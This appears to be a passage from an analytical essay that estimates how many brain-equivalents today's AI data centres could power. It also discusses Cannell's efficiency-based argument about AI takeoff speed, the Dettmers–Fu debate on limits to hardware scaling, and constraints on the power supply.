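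Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest AI data centre in November was Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, which had 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware and had overtaken Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, as much as New York State uses at its peak.

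| Power per brain-equivalent | New Carlisle | All AI data centres, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kW | about 1 million | 30 million |
| 100 kW | about 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 700 MW (seven-layer network for each neuron) | 1 | about 40 |

These are upper limits, because a site doesn't always run at full capacity. GPUs use only about 40 per cent of the power in AI data centres, so if the one kilowatt covers only the GPU, New Carlisle could run about half a million brain-equivalents. Epoch AI's power estimate for a site is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time.

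A machine can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so a million brain-equivalents would work as many hours as more than four million people. If each one drew 100 kilowatts, the whole site would replace only about 45,000 people, too few to make much difference to a national workforce. An energy gap can therefore limit how many machines run long before it limits what one machine can do.

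The number matters for some predictions about AI. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* notes that a scenario with many remotely operated robots would basically be unworkable if each robot needed 10,000 high-end GPUs. At 700 watts per GPU, each robot would use 7 megawatts and cost nearly $7,000 an hour to run, and New Carlisle could control only about 150 such robots.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* applies similar arithmetic to a whole civilization:

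N = f × P × η / C

where N is the number of brain-equivalents, P is the civilization's total power, f is the fraction it spends on computing, η is the number of operations per joule, and C is the number of operations per second that match one brain. With a C of 10^16 and an η of 10^12, each brain-equivalent needs 10 kilowatts. All the energy people now use, about 20 trillion watts, would then support two billion brain-equivalents, give or take a factor of ten.

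The paper's conclusion that physical capacity isn't what limits machine thought is too strong. Its two billion brain-equivalents are fewer than the number of people alive, and running them would take all the energy the world now uses. If chips became ten times as efficient, one brain-equivalent for each of 10 billion people would still take half that energy. With chips a hundred times as efficient, it would take 5 per cent.

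Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, expects demand to limit the number of digital minds before computing power does. He estimates that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s, though his range spans several orders of magnitude. He counts systems that show traits such as stable goals, a personality and general intelligence, not copies of brains. One model on one cluster of GPUs might talk to a hundred people as a hundred different virtual friends, so his figures don't depend on each mind having as much computing power as a brain.

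### What machines get for the extra energy

Machines can run faster than brains, exist in many copies, share what they learn, work without rest and grow larger than a skull. In a rough calculation, the power needed is

power = 20 watts × g × s × m × n

where g is how many times more energy the machine needs than a brain for the same reasoning, s is its speed compared with a person's, m is its size compared with a brain, and n is the number of machines running. New Carlisle's power is 52 million times a brain's, so the four numbers multiplied together can't exceed 52 million. At one kilowatt per brain-equivalent, g is 50, which leaves a factor of about a million for speed, size and number. At 100 kilowatts, g is 5,000, which leaves about 10,000. That would be enough for ten machines, each ten times the size of a brain and a hundred times as fast.

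The calculation is too favorable to machines because faster chips usually need more energy per operation and larger networks need longer wires. Speed is also harder to get than chip specifications suggest. Chips switch about a million times as fast as neurons can fire, but a GPU uses most of that speed to work through a huge network piece by piece. In Cannell's example, 1,000 GPUs run 1,000 copies at human speed, but they can't simply run one copy 1,000 times as fast.

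Faster thinking helps less when a project has to wait for something else. Suppose a project takes 90 days of thinking and 10 days of laboratory tests. A machine that thinks 100 times as fast would finish in 10.9 days, only about nine times as fast overall.

An energy gap barely affects how AI systems share knowledge, because copying a trained model takes almost no energy. Each running copy uses more energy than a brain, but the owner can switch off copies that nobody needs, while a brain uses most of its energy even when idle. An accounting firm could run 1,000 copies in the month before taxes are due and ten for the rest of the year. The ability to work continuously also remains an advantage, and the owner depends on it to spread the cost of the hardware over more hours.

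A high g is more likely to limit an AI system's size. Kaura thought the birth canal limited the size of the human brain, whereas Dettmers says a pregnant woman's gut couldn't supply enough energy for two larger brains. Neither limit applies to a data centre, but a machine the size of a thousand brains would need a megawatt if g were 50, and 20 gigawatts if g were a million. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts when it is complete in 2028.

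### Would an efficient brain mean slower progress?

Cannell cares about the brain's efficiency mainly because of what it implies about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the brain were a million times less efficient than the practical limits allow, chips could improve by a factor of a million after matching it. This might take two decades at the usual pace, but AI systems that designed better chips could make it much faster. If the brain is already near the limits, chips will have little room left to improve once they match it. Cannell therefore expects a slower takeoff.

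Commenters on his posts replied that AI could improve quickly without better chips. One imagined an AI agent that costs $20,000 a year and does worse than a low-performing human worker, so it wouldn't change the economy much. But after a few more years of research, or perhaps only months, better algorithms alone might let an agent that costs the same outperform very capable people.

Cannell's own figures support part of this reply. He thinks a brain-sized AI system could run on about a kilowatt, and says human workers cost 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the energy they use. In the same discussion, he and a critic agreed that a machine a hundred or a thousand times less efficient than a brain would still be practical, while one a billion times less efficient would not. He also said not knowing the brain's algorithms was what held AI back.

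The answer depends mainly on whether algorithms much better than the brain's exist. Cannell thinks brains and artificial networks need similar amounts of computing for similar tasks, and takes this as evidence that neither is wasteful. A commenter objected that some third method might be far better than both. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times per second, so a brain that has to react in half a second has time for no more than about 500 steps in a row. Evolution couldn't have used a method that needs thousands of steps in a row for such a reaction, even if it needed less computing overall.

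The commenter's example was a program that calculates a sine. If it has to answer within two ticks of the processor's clock, it needs a huge table of answers worked out in advance. With 200 ticks, it can calculate the answer instead. Cannell replied that long sequences of steps use more energy than this suggests, because the processor has to keep fetching data from distant memory. That is a real disadvantage, but its size probably varies from task to task, and we can't work it out from the brain's efficiency.

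Companies could also run many brain-equivalents at today's efficiency. A million AI researchers would probably speed up progress, but not a millionfold, since many would duplicate each other's work or wait for the same experiments. If each equal step forward takes ten times as many researchers as the last, going from 1,000 researchers to a million adds only three steps.

If the brain is near the limits, Cannell has a good argument against one kind of sudden takeoff, in which AI systems become vastly more efficient by redesigning conventional chips. His argument doesn't rule out a fast takeoff through better algorithms or more machines.

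### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of hardware

In his essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Dettmers makes a broader argument, mostly about whether computers can keep getting better. As a doctoral student, he had already written that silicon could never pack in as much computing as a brain does on 20 watts, because it would overheat and nobody could manufacture it.

Dettmers starts with the distance that data has to travel. A processor's caches, which are small stores of memory on the chip, all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because they are farther from the part that does the arithmetic. Smaller transistors improve arithmetic much more than they improve the movement of data. Dettmers says engineers could easily build a chip that does 10^19 operations per second, but its memory couldn't supply data fast enough to make it useful. Component costs are consistent with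 this argument. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, fast memory accounts for 63 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 per cent in early 2024.

Dettmers claims that GPUs reached their best performance for the price around 2018, and that later gains came from changes engineers can make only once. One was putting faster memory beside the processor. Another was shortening numbers from 16 bits to 8 and then 4, and he thinks any further change of this kind would involve a trade-off. He expects improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

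He combines this with the claim that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. Suppose each equal gain in an AI system's performance takes ten times as much computing as the last. If computing also becomes ten times cheaper each time, a $1 billion project still costs $1 billion. If it gets no cheaper, three more gains raise the cost to $1 trillion. In December 2025 he said this kind of scaling had one or two more years left.

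Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego and a vice-president at Together AI, replied that month. The company's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his main points. Developers often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' arithmetic capacity when they train a model, and less than 10 per cent when they run one. Existing models are also a poor guide to what current chips can do, because developers trained them on older ones.

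Fu's figures leave room for a fivefold gain, from using 20 per cent of chip capacity to using all of it, but that gain could be made only once. Some of the capacity goes unused because chips often sit idle while they wait for memory, which supports Dettmers. Still, a fivefold gain would equal about six years of progress at the 2.7-year doubling time for GPU efficiency that Ho and colleagues cite.

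Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, is more optimistic. In *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he argues that designing models, software and chips together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one, which would take about seven doublings. Dettmers would expect fewer doublings, because he thinks related improvements tend to overlap.

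The newest chips give Dettmers some support. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* compares NVIDIA's Rubin with its predecessor, Blackwell, and finds that Rubin performs no more operations per joule at peak, because each chip draws about twice the power. But Rubin can move almost three times as much data per second, so it may still do more useful work per joule.

The evidence so far goes against his suspicion that AI models were reaching a plateau. OpenAI's best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose about eightfold between July and September 2026, even with the same harness. This doesn't refute his forecast about scaling, which allowed for another year or two, and some of the gain may have come from better training methods rather than more computing.

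Dettmers's title also sounds more extreme than his view of what AI can do. He defines AGI to include physical work, and he thinks robots will have little impact because data from the physical world is too expensive to collect. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), a debate between Dettmers and Fu, he advised people to use AI agents or be left behind. Both men thought AI's effect would depend on how useful it is and how widely people adopt it.

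### Can the power supply keep up?

The more energy computers need compared with brains, the more power stations it takes to run the same amount of machine reasoning. So far, companies have kept building data centers. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 projects announced since early 2021 that would each need over 100 megawatts. Developers of the largest projects plan to build their own power supply instead of relying on the grid.

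Announced projects don't always get built. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. The equipment may be harder to find than the money. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* explains that the makers of turbines, transformers and switchgear would need new factories, which are worth building only if demand lasts 10 to 30 years. Many of these companies have small profit margins and lost money in earlier booms, so they are reluctant to expand.

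Training could reach a limit before everyday use does, because developers have been increasing the computing used for it so quickly. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates that one of the largest training runs in 2026 uses about 83 gigawatt-hours of electricity. If the computing for such a run keeps growing 3.5-fold a year and chips don't improve, a single run in 2035 would use about 6,700 terawatt-hours, or 16 times what all the world's data centres used in 2024. With chips a hundred times as efficient, it would use 67 terawatt-hours, about what seven or eight sites the size of New Carlisle could supply in a year. But a hundredfold improvement is most of what Ho and colleagues think conventional chips can still achieve.
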